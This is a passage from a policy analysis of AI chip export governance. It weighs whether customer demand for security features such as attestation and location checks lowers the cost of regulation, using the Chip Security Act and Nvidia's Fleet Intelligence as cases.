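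Gloria Z thinks governance should build on commercial demand, and points out that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use this technology for private AI services. These companies have good reason to make their software easier to audit, which would also help a regulator. But Gloria Z expects them to gain little from defending against extreme adversaries, so commercial demand may not fund the physical hardening that a regulator needs most.

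The best candidates to fund physical hardening are AI developers who fear theft by states. A foreign intelligence service could recruit a data center technician or seize the building. According to CNAS's December paper, the H100's protection fails against anyone with physical access, from insiders at American AI companies and data centers to foreign adversaries with smuggled chips. A developer aiming for either of RAND's top two security levels, which require resistance to physical attack, would want hardening even if no regulator existed.

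This group is small but has a lot of money. O'Gara and colleagues write that only a handful of developers operate at the frontier, and that they typically train their models on large numbers of advanced chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. A 1% surcharge on one developer's order of that size would raise $30 million, about the cost of the development program that IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* calls for. However, only some of these developers may be willing to pay for enclosures.

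Blockchain companies might add to the demand. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) argues that their applications need hardware that stays secure even if its manufacturer and the people who hold it can't be trusted. This is closer to a regulator's requirements than anything most AI tenants ask for, but the paper proposes research and doesn't show that anyone will buy such hardware.

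CNAS's claim therefore holds up better for research than for finished products, because customers and regulators could want different things to happen when someone breaks the seal. To protect weights, the enclosure only has to delete the keys. If it also deletes the chip's identity key, the chip will fail its next location check but may still be able to compute. A regulator trying to stop smuggling would prefer the chip to disable itself permanently, for instance by blowing internal fuses. A false alarm would then destroy the owner's $30,000 chip, whereas deleting the keys would only cause some downtime.

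If Nvidia sold the hardening as an option, developers guarding valuable models might buy it, but smugglers would order the ordinary version. To make sure smuggled chips had it, Nvidia would have to build it into every chip, including those for customers who would rather not pay for it.

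## Whether customer demand lowers the cost of adoption

The sales argument holds only if enough buyers want governance features for their own protection to lower the cost for everyone else. Whether demand lowers the cost depends on the type of cost, because customers might pay for a circuit that protects them but have no reason to pay for a government inspector.

### What adoption costs

| Cost | What a shared feature saves | What governance still adds |
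|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Signing keys, secure boot and attestation, if the chipmaker builds them for customers | Timing and reporting software, hardening against the owner |
| Chip area and performance | Circuits that customers already use | Circuits with no other purpose |
| Verification servers and staff | Part of the attestation service | Landmark servers, people to follow up missing replies |
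| Sales lost to distrust | Nothing | Buyers who don't want a foreign government informed |
| Political resistance | Some, if customers like the security | Opposition to the reporting |

Using the same chip features for customer security and governance saves the most on engineering. For example, a location check needs a chip that can sign its reply, and Nvidia has already built that ability for attestation.

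Even a feature with no customer use could take up little chip area. Petrie's 10,000 off-switch blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. The effect on performance varies more, since confidential computing slows some workloads by about 1% and others by more than a third. Tenants who want the protection have already accepted that slowdown. It is a drawback of governance only if a regulator makes everyone keep the feature on, including tenants who run public models and have no weights to hide.

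Staff costs are harder to share. Suppose a million exported chips respond to location checks. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff would replace about 4,500 of them each year. Those chips would stop responding, and someone would have to confirm that each one hadn't gone to a smuggler. The owner's records would help, but a regulator that suspects the owner can't rely on them alone.

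The cost of distrust is the hardest to estimate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether technical controls would preserve global trust in American technology, but nobody has published a good estimate of the sales at stake.

### Published estimates

The lowest estimate comes from IAPS, which in 2024 put the cost of a software-only, delay-based location check at under $1 million, including several years of maintenance. Spread over a million chips, that would be less than $1 per chip.

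In January 2024, CNAS estimated that the much harder job of making the hardware secure enough for governance would take 18 months to four years, assuming leading chip firms do the work. The estimate is of time rather than money. IFP's proposed program of around $30 million over three years gives a rough idea of the development budget, but it wouldn't cover putting the result into every chip.

The most thorough comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It concludes that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost." Its preferred system times signed replies from chips and follows up suspicious cases with physical inspections. A third party certified by the Commerce Department would run the servers.

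The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare timed replies with inspections, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Jacob Feldgoise, one of them, told Tavenner that inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. That is a strong result, although it depends on the scenarios covering the ways smugglers would really respond. It also measures value to an enforcement agency, and a location check could be the cheapest way to find smuggled chips but worth nothing to the chips' buyers.

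CSET's analysis also suggests that the IAPS figure covers the weakest version. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary, summarizes the options for signing replies. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option, while new hardware is the most secure but would leave out chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise.

R Street also cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 landmark servers. At an illustrative $20,000 a year per server, the network would cost $780,000 to $10 million a year. The IAPS budget would therefore cover only a small network or very cheap servers. But even $10 million a year is only $10 a year per chip for a million chips that cost around $30,000 each. The cost of engineering and servers is unlikely to stop chipmakers from offering location checks.

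### When a customer would accept a feature

A customer who is free to choose should accept a feature when

security value > price + expected harm from outside access

The burden of adopting the feature includes any slowdown and staff time. The expected harm to the customer is the probability that someone else's access to the feature causes a loss, multiplied by the size of that loss.

The Malaysian cloud company's chips cost $30,000 each. The other figures here are illustrative and cover one chip's working life. Suppose the company faces a 2% chance of losing a chip to theft or tampering, and a signed inventory check would prevent half of those losses. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $30,000 = $300. It costs $100, and the company keeps the results to itself. There is still a 0.1% chance that an attacker uses the new software to do $30,000 of damage, an expected loss of $30.

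Now suppose the same check must also report to the US Commerce Department. Answering the department's questions raises the check's price to $150. The company also estimates a 1% chance that a report leads to a loss as large as the chip's price, for instance because a mistaken accusation drives away a tenant or makes a supplier refuse repairs. That adds $300 of expected harm.

| Per chip (illustrative) | Owner keeps the results | Mandatory reporting |
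|---|---|---|
| Security value | $300 | $300 |
| Price | $100 | $150 |
| Expected harm | $30 | $330 |
| Net gain or loss | +$170 | −$180 |

The company would buy the private version and refuse the reporting version. Its decision depends on the assumed 1% chance of a damaging report. If it thought the chance was below 0.4%, it would accept reporting too. An American cloud company might well think the chance is that low, but a Malaysian company that has just seen the US government restrict chip shipments to its country might think it is higher.

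A feature with a larger security value can be worth adopting despite the same harm. Suppose a developer rents 400 chips to run a model worth $78 million, the estimate RAND cites for GPT-4's training cost, and confidential computing lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point. The protection is worth $78 million × 0.01 ÷ 400 = $1,950 per chip. A 3% slowdown costs the equivalent of $900 per chip, so after subtracting that and $330 of expected harm, the developer still gains $720 per chip. Customer demand is therefore a much better argument for confidential computing than for location checks, at least among developers with something valuable to steal.

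If the law requires reporting, the Malaysian company can no longer buy the same chip without it, so it has to compare an Nvidia chip that reports with whatever else it could buy. If the Nvidia chip is worth $5,000 more to the company than the best alternative, the company will buy it despite the $180 loss. Nvidia loses only the customers for whom its advantage is smaller than $180. It would lose more of them if competing chips from other countries improved.

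A mandate can succeed without customer demand, but demand can reduce the loss that customers absorb, which would give them less reason to lobby against the mandate or look for another supplier.

### Counting only the extra cost

If a chipmaker builds a security feature for its customers anyway, governance should be charged only with what it adds:

extra cost = cost of both together − cost of security alone

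Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that attestation costs $50 million to develop and a location check built on it costs another $2 million. A chipmaker that already sells attestation would spend $2 million to add the location check, rather than the $52 million it would spend starting from nothing. Attributing the full $52 million to governance would overstate its cost for that chipmaker by a factor of 26.

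Advocates have to apply the same rule to the benefits. If the Malaysian company can already get the inventory check without reporting, adding reporting gives it no extra security. The $300 security benefit therefore doesn't count in favor of reporting, which adds $50 to the price and $300 in expected harm. Given a choice, the company will take the version that doesn't report. Security can help sell reporting only if the chipmaker refuses to sell the security separately, and only to customers who value the security enough to accept the higher price and expected harm.

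Nvidia already ships attestation, so the engineering savings exist whether or not anyone markets location checks as customer security. The remaining work is mostly hardening that few owners would buy, which limits how much the sales argument can still lower the cost of adoption.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require governance features before customers demand them. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips from reaching China after a legal sale abroad. Its supporters have also presented it as a way to improve customers' security. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists theft alongside diversion as a danger to exported chips and claims that the required mechanisms would help allies protect their computing hardware.

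The draft would accept any of four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips and has kept secure control of them
- location checks that time replies to a landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Department decides can verify location with significant confidence

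Audits and certifications don't need any feature on the chip. The draft also doesn't require location hardware. To account for lost sales, the department could waive the requirements if competing foreign chips undermined the law and extending US controls to those chips didn't solve the problem.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro smuggling indictment (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable." Periodic audits still count as a mechanism.

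Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The objection is sound, and the replica servers in the Supermicro case show what preparation can look like.

In July 2026, senators added the bill to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to an article on the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) page. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill had changed little and was set to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not released the final text or passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every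 year for half a century.

Customer demand is most likely to help when a company is choosing between mechanisms. Suppose audits would cost the Malaysian company $100 per chip and timed checks would cost $150. The company has to satisfy the Commerce Department either way, so the harm from reporting is roughly the same under both. The security value of the timed checks therefore only has to exceed the $50 difference in price. If that value is $300, the figure used earlier, the company would choose the timed checks.

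Customer demand can lower the cost of adoption only if the department lets companies choose their approach. CSET recommends letting them choose during a testing period, after which the department could mandate a single approach. Rehman reads the committee's text as leaving the choice to the department. An American company that can certify its own chips might find paperwork cheaper than either option.

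The Chip Security Act would not promote operating licences. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The wording it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch. It doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one or remove any power the Commerce Department has under other laws. Representative Foster plans to propose a separate licensing requirement next year, according to Infobae.

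### Who supports it and who opposes it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). SIA's members would have to meet the requirements and could lose sales as a result.

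Foster, who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He said the company's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. This is one politician's recollection, but it fits CSET's finding. Nvidia also announced on November 30 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its location-tracking software. Claims that country-level tracking is infeasible now look weak, and it is fairer to call it untested, since CSET wants a period of testing before the government settles on a method.

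The companies that would supply the tracking also have money at stake. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (February 2026) urges Congress to pass the bill and presents location verification as existing technology. GeoComply sells that technology, and its product page, *Location verification for export controls*, invites exporters to book a demonstration. A mandate could give GeoComply customers who would never have bought tracking for their own protection. Its support for the bill is evidence that a supplier expects to make money from compliance, not that chip buyers want the feature.

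Other critics focus on what the checks would achieve. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for someone with ties to China. A location check can't distinguish between these uses. This is a good objection to treating location as proof of lawful use, but the check could still help against smuggling.

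R Street makes the argument that matters most for customers, which is that using a chip's trusted execution environment for location checks would defeat the environment's purpose by adding a network path to the part of the chip that protects confidential data. This goes too far, because attestation already exchanges messages with the outside through the host machine, and a location check could use the same route. But new firmware can contain new flaws, and attackers could target the landmark servers. In the acceptance model, these risks raise the $30 of expected harm for every customer, including those who never feared theft.

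The bill's history gives little evidence that security benefits reduce political resistance. Chip companies opposed it even though its supporters promised protection against theft. The Standard describes Nvidia's openness to export limits in late November as a notable shift. The shift came after the Supermicro indictment, amid intense scrutiny of Nvidia's chief executive, and in the week he was due to testify to Congress. Those pressures explain the timing much better than any growth in customer demand.

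### Easier export licences as an incentive

The main alternative is to reward the chipmaker with access to foreign markets, as CNAS proposed in both of its 2024 papers. The January paper relied on advance export market commitments, which the government would make before anyone had built the features. The December paper would exempt chips with specified features from new restrictions. In October 2023, the Commerce Department had already asked for ideas for exempting hardware that could limit the training of dangerous models.

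Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a detailed rule based on this idea. At the time, an exception let each company in many countries receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without an export licence. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 for companies in places with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certification. The Malaysian company's 400 chips would exceed the lower limit, so it would need certified chips or a licence for the rest.

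Certification would let a chipmaker sell each such customer up to 1,500 more chips a year without a licence, worth about $37.5 million. If only a tenth of that were profit, one customer would bring in $3.75 million a year, several times what IAPS estimates it would cost to develop and maintain a simple location check. The chipmaker would therefore profit even if no buyer valued the location data.

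The incentive could also lead chipmakers to add features that customers won't pay for. Burga's certification requires chips to resist tampering, or at least show evidence of it, and covers chips that slow down when someone moves them to a forbidden country. A chipmaker might build both features to keep a market open. Burga prefers this incentive to a blanket mandate because some features still need years of research, and a mandate could force companies to install them before they work. But his timetable looks optimistic. He would start certifying self-throttling chips after ten months, while CNAS thought adequate hardware security would take at least 18.

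Such a promise is valuable only if the government keeps it. The exception that Burga wanted to amend came from a rule issued in January 2025. The Commerce Department declined to enforce that rule, then formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rescinding rule also removed an authorization for trusted data centers. Burga had cited that authorization as a working example of conditional access because applicants had to show they could verify that their chips stayed in the approved country. A chipmaker that started a two-year hardware project in January 2025 to earn these rewards would have lost them before finishing it.

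But the new rule may also make a licensing incentive more valuable. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exceptions for certain US-related parties. According to The Standard, Nvidia warned in July that the proposed restrictions could have "a material impact on our business." If the Commerce Department offered faster approval for chips with location checks, chipmakers would have a stronger reason to add the checks than customer demand has so far provided. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act raised the possibility of such a reward for chips with stronger mechanisms.

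Licensing can also create customer demand. Burga cites the precedent of a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard and advertise this to attract customers. Export rules could likewise give chipmakers a reason to add security features that customers later come to value. But the precedent is more encouraging for confidential computing, which also keeps outsiders away from a customer's data, than for location checks, which give an outsider information about the customer.

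## How Nvidia's monitoring tool went from optional to required

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a real test of the sales argument. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software to help data center operators keep their GPUs running. Less than a year later, the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it to show US auditors which chips they had and where. Nvidia had earlier explained, during a dispute, what kind of tracking it considered acceptable.

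### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's security. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that someone could track the chips' users or disable the chips remotely. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China.

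Nvidia denied the allegation and, days later, rejected the idea of kill switches, which would let someone shut down a chip without its user's consent. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* quotes the company as saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Nvidia argued that hackers could exploit such features, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Some people had suggested the "find my phone" feature as a model. Nvidia replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

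That reply implied a standard for acceptable tracking: it should be software, and the user should be able to refuse it and control it.

The dispute also suggests that distrust can hurt a chipmaker before it builds any governance features. Nvidia says the H20 had none of the features in question, and the suspicion came from what American experts had said about such chips. The regulator may also have had motives besides security. CSIS notes that Beijing has used US export controls to justify investing in domestic chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads, which would gain if Chinese buyers stopped trusting Nvidia.

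### An optional fleet monitor

In December 2025, Nvidia announced "an opt-in, customer-installed service" for data center operators. A software agent on each server would send measurements to a cloud service, where the operator could view them on a dashboard. Operators could use the measurements to find overheating machines, stay within their energy budgets and spot failing parts early. The agent could read a GPU's settings but not change them, and Nvidia planned to publish the agent's source code. The company repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It mentioned location only in saying that the dashboard could group machines enrolled at the same site.

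Reuters described another use the same month, in a story carried by The Standard. Its sources said Nvidia had built location verification technology and been demonstrating it privately for months. The software would indicate which country a chip was in by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Blackwell chips would get it first because they supported attestation better than earlier generations.

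An Nvidia official told Reuters that the company built the software to let customers track their chips' overall computing performance. That may well be true, since large operators commonly monitor their machines this way. But the private demonstrations show that Nvidia knew before the release that the software could also help locate smuggled chips, when the White House and members of both parties in Congress were already calling for measures against smuggling.

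### The general release

Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates Nvidia's technical post to May 11. The service was free for owners and operators of Nvidia's data center GPUs and for cloud tenants.

In the post, Nvidia focused on faults in large clusters, where one hotspot or badly configured driver can slow a job and make an operator miss its service commitments. The agent collects data on temperature, power, memory errors and the links between GPUs. The cloud service compares new errors with the machine's history, recommends repairs and can alert staff by email or Slack. Operators also get an inventory of their GPUs, reports on downtime and energy use, and a daily integrity check based on attestation.

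The neocloud Lambda and another cloud company, IREN, tested the service before its release. Lambda found it useful, saying the alerts caught both active failures and early warning signs. Nvidia published this praise in its own post, so it is not an independent review, but it describes benefits to Lambda's own operations.

Nvidia did not mention export controls, smuggling or location verification in the post. It again described grouping machines by site, and the phrase "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location" suggests that the operator labels the location rather than the service measuring it. The integrity check would also help an auditor identify which chip was responding, but a customer reading the post would have had no reason to think of audits.

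Nvidia let customers read the agent's source code or have the agent write sample output to their own machines before sending anything. These checks make it much harder to hide tracking inside the agent, but they don't show what Nvidia's cloud service could infer from the data it receives.

### From partner status to a requirement

Pressure on Nvidia grew in 2026. After the Supermicro indictment in March, the Senate Banking Committee published a letter in June asking whether Nvidia's board was exercising "meaningful oversight" of the company's export control compliance. Nvidia reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers. It also told cloud providers to keep at least 51% of their computing services for customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware.

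In early November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partner status brings a public endorsement and preferred access to chips, so refusing could put a company at a disadvantage. Elsewhere the tool remained voluntary. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) adds that, by default, users did not have to share their location with Nvidia or the US government. A spokesperson had earlier said that regulators who wanted data would contact the users directly.

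On November 30, Nvidia announced a broader requirement, saying it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for "non-US Neocloud providers." It now described the product as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* points out that the announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet three House committees in private.

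| Date | Who has to use it | Purpose Nvidia gives in public | Role of location |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nobody | Uptime, energy use, consistent settings | Groups machines by site; Reuters reports a country check |
| May 2026 | Nobody | Inventory, health, integrity | Groups machines by site |
| Early November 2026 | Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking partner status, according to Bloomberg | No official statement | Records where each GPU is, according to Bloomberg |
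| November 30, 2026 | Neoclouds outside the United States | Combating smuggling and diversion | Customers verify it for BIS audits |

### What Nvidia has left open

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the number is growing. It doesn't say how many GPUs it has sold, or how many belong to neoclouds outside the United States, so readers can't calculate what percentage the tool covers.

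Judging by other numbers, the percentage is probably small. In May, Nvidia said it ran hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips is over four times Fleet Intelligence's stated coverage. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed. At $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 150,000 chips, though some of the money probably paid for other server parts. The United States and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion, and the company denies wrongdoing.

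Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also didn't define "non-US Neocloud," so it's unclear whether a company with headquarters in Illinois and machines in Malaysia would count. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* refers at one point to data centers outside the United States, while TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* refers to non-American providers. The wording also seems to leave out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, which a smuggler's shell company could claim to be.

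Nvidia also didn't say which chip generations the requirement covers. This matters because Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation on Hopper chips such as the H100. An audit of H100s through the tool would depend on what the agent reported from a server the owner controls. The agent's code is public, so a dishonest owner could write a version that kept reporting the serial numbers of chips it had already sold. A Blackwell chip's signature would make this much harder. The launch post doesn't list Ampere, the generation before Hopper, as supported, although C4ADS found Ampere chips moving through smuggling routes.

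TecnoAndroid notes that it is also unclear how the tool checks location. Auditors might receive a delay-based estimate, an internet address or just the site name that the operator entered. A site name would help an honest operator organize its records, but a smuggler could leave the old name in place.

Nvidia hasn't said what data BIS will get or who will send it. In its announcement, customers verify the hardware, but TechRadar describes Nvidia as verifying it during BIS inspections. An operator that prepares a report at BIS's request can see what leaves the company, but if Nvidia sends the data from its own servers, the operator might never know what BIS received.

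According to TechRadar, Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any penalties. The obvious penalty is refusing further sales. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections.

### Responses and the Senate hearing

One early response came from International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a regional hub in Malaysia. Its business depends on customers in the region getting chips, though it isn't a neocloud itself. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, who called the new US export rules "another hurdle." He worried about "vilifying an entire region," since customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. But he said his company would use Fleet Intelligence "if this can help us get approved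 over there by promising to implement it."

Rudometkin gave access to chips as his reason for accepting the tool and didn't mention overheating servers or tampered firmware. His answer fits the licensing incentives that CNAS and Burga proposed better than the idea that customers will accept governance because they want security.

Foreign governments may object more strongly than sellers do. The Chinese regulator objected in 2025, even though no tracking requirement was in force. CSIS warned in its earlier analysis of the Chip Security Act that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe might look for chips with less American oversight. It compared this to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering F-35 fighter jet purchases, partly over concerns that the US could control the jet through its software. The comparison has limits, because the jet's rising cost was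 another reason, and a neocloud may have trouble finding an equally good alternative to Nvidia's chips.

Software experts were more favorable before the requirement, telling Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia could build location verification without weakening its chips' security. Some technology policy experts worried that a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls later, according to Export Compliance Daily. Nvidia has widened the purpose of Fleet Intelligence and made some customers use it, but hasn't announced any power to slow or stop a chip.

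At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports. He presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool to help detect and prevent this. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports his explanation that detection is difficult because Nvidia can see very little after it sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems and sell those to data centers and cloud companies. An agent running on the finished server could give Nvidia information after these later sales.

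The Megaspeed case shows the value and the limits of such a tool. Huang had said in the fall that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs in Megaspeed's deployments. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said those chips were now reportedly turning up in data centers in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Even an accurate count can't show where chips went afterward, but a daily signed check would reveal that a running chip had stopped responding.

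But Huang also said that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes (AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* quotes the exchange). Fleet Intelligence can't report on boxed servers, so Nvidia would still need people to open the boxes.

### A compliance rule that was quick to introduce

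Advocates of the sales argument can point out that Nvidia announced the requirement less than seven months after the general release. By then it had an agent, a cloud service, an attestation process and more than 100,000 enrolled GPUs. It didn't announce any new chip or firmware, and it didn't wait for Congress. A chipmaker starting from nothing would have had to write the software, build the servers and persuade operators to install something that nobody had tested on a large fleet.

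This is good evidence that a customer product can save engineering time. It also suggests that customers help find problems early, since Nvidia developed the service with feedback from cloud companies that wanted it to work for their own reasons.

The evidence that customer demand made the requirement possible is weaker. Fleet Intelligence was free, so its adoption doesn't show that anyone would pay for it. Nvidia could also impose the tool even on operators who disliked it, because cloud companies want its chips. And so far Nvidia has only been quick to announce the requirement, which has no public start date.

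The savings also depend on whether the customer product already contained the location check. If the May release included the delay-based check that Reuters described, Nvidia already had most of what an audit needs but hadn't advertised it. If Nvidia added the check later, customers had accepted a health monitor without the part that matters most for governance. If the tool just records the site that an operator enters, Nvidia hasn't yet introduced a location check that would hinder a smuggler. The first possibility would best support the claim that a customer product sped up governance, but it would also make Nvidia's silence about location in the launch post harder to defend.

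### A tool whose purpose changed

For a neocloud outside the United States, Fleet Intelligence no longer meets the standard Nvidia implied in August 2025. It is still software, and the operator can inspect the agent. But it is no longer optional, and the operator has less control if an outside auditor relies on the results.

Suppose the Malaysian cloud company enrolled its four hundred chips in May 2026 to catch overheating servers. If it disliked the service, it could uninstall the agent and lose only a dashboard. After November 30, it has to keep the agent running, and it could lose its supply of chips if it uninstalls it. The inventory its staff used to plan repairs may become evidence in a government audit. A gap in the data, which once indicated a broken network cable, could also lead to an investigation.

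The company still gets its alerts, but the requirement didn't create that benefit, because the tool was already free and operators who wanted the dashboard could ask for access in May. The requirement mainly affects operators who didn't want the tool, hadn't heard of it or hadn't got around to installing it. Some in the last two groups may be glad of the push, but those who had considered the tool and refused it presumably thought the benefits weren't worth the trouble.

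The evidence doesn't show that Nvidia deceived its customers. Nvidia called the tool optional in 2025 but didn't promise to keep it optional. Reuters had reported the location feature before the general release, so a careful buyer could have seen that this might happen. Nvidia also announced the new purpose openly. An audit in which the customer does the verifying would be consistent with its earlier assurance that regulators would approach users directly. The tool doesn't violate Nvidia's pledge against kill switches, because a read-only agent can't shut down a chip.

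Still, the next time Nvidia offers an optional monitoring tool, a foreign operator could reasonably ask whether it will become compulsory, and might wait before installing it. That delay would be a drawback of the current requirement, though it would affect a different product. American neoclouds have less reason to wait, because Nvidia exempted them this time.

### How far one case goes

Fleet Intelligence shows that a chipmaker can turn a voluntary customer tool into a condition of doing business within a year, without waiting for Congress to require it. This is consistent with both readings, since Nvidia's work for customers made the rule easier to introduce, and the rule changed what those customers had agreed to.

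One case can't show that the customer benefits caused the change or reduced opposition to it. Under the same political pressure, Nvidia might have imposed a purpose-built tracking tool, perhaps a few months later. Nvidia's market position is also unusual. A smaller chipmaker that tried the same thing might lose its customers to Nvidia.

The case also doesn't show whether the tool reduces smuggling. Nvidia hasn't published how many missing chips Fleet Intelligence has revealed or how many false alarms it has produced.

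The most informative missing number is how many GPUs at neoclouds outside the United States were enrolled before Nvidia attached any conditions. If most were, those companies had accepted the monitoring for their own reasons, and the requirement mainly added an auditor. If most of the 100,000 belonged to American companies, Nvidia tested the tool on customers it later exempted, then required it of others who had not chosen it.

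## Whether one feature can serve customers and regulators

Fleet Intelligence now helps an operator look after its machines and helps an outsider check on the operator. Whether a feature can honestly be said to do both depends on details that words like "secure" and "trusted" leave out.

### Five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has five parts: the claim, the party that relies on it, the attacker it should withstand, whoever holds the keys, and whoever sees the result. The middle of this list draws most on Schoen (2004), *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, a response to plans for security chips in personal computers. Schoen, who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that anyone judging a security system must ask whose policy it enforces and against what sort of attacker. He pointed out that a software company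 that locks out unauthorized tools for disabled users is also pursuing a security goal, even if most people would find that goal repugnant.

Keys and results need their own lines because a feature can stop the right attacker and still let a third party read or switch off what it protects. For one attested chip in the Malaysian data center, the two versions look like this:

| Part | The Canadian developer's guarantee | The Commerce Department's guarantee |
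|---|---|---|
| Claim | This is a genuine Nvidia GPU running firmware the developer approves | This chip is still in Malaysia, and its location check is intact |
| Who relies on it | The developer | The department |
| Attacker | Hackers and the cloud company | The cloud company, and perhaps the developer |
| Who holds the keys | The chip holds the signing key, and the developer controls the key to its weights | The chip holds the signing key, and the cloud company can't copy or replace it |
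| Who sees the result | The developer | The department and whoever runs the landmark server |

Both guarantees rest on the same kind of signature, and both are meant to hold even if the cloud company is an attacker. They differ in what is claimed and who sees the result. One feature can fairly be said to serve both parties if adding the department's guarantee leaves the developer's unchanged. It does here, because the department learns which country the chip is in but gains no access to the weights.

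The test comes out differently when the customer is the cloud company. The company wants to know that its chips are genuine and that no hacker or thief has interfered with them, and it expects the results to go to its own staff. If the results also go to the department, the feature has to treat the customer as a possible attacker. An operating licence also changes who controls the keys, because the issuer gains the power to stop the chip. The cloud company might still agree to this supervision, but a brochure that mentioned only theft would mislead it.

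In CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, Andreas Schumacher criticizes policymakers for using "trusted" chips to mean such different things as better cybersecurity, export enforcement, safer supply chains and even trade protection. He calls customer security an inbound problem because it concerns the products that the United States and its allies receive, and export control an outbound problem because it concerns what adversaries receive.

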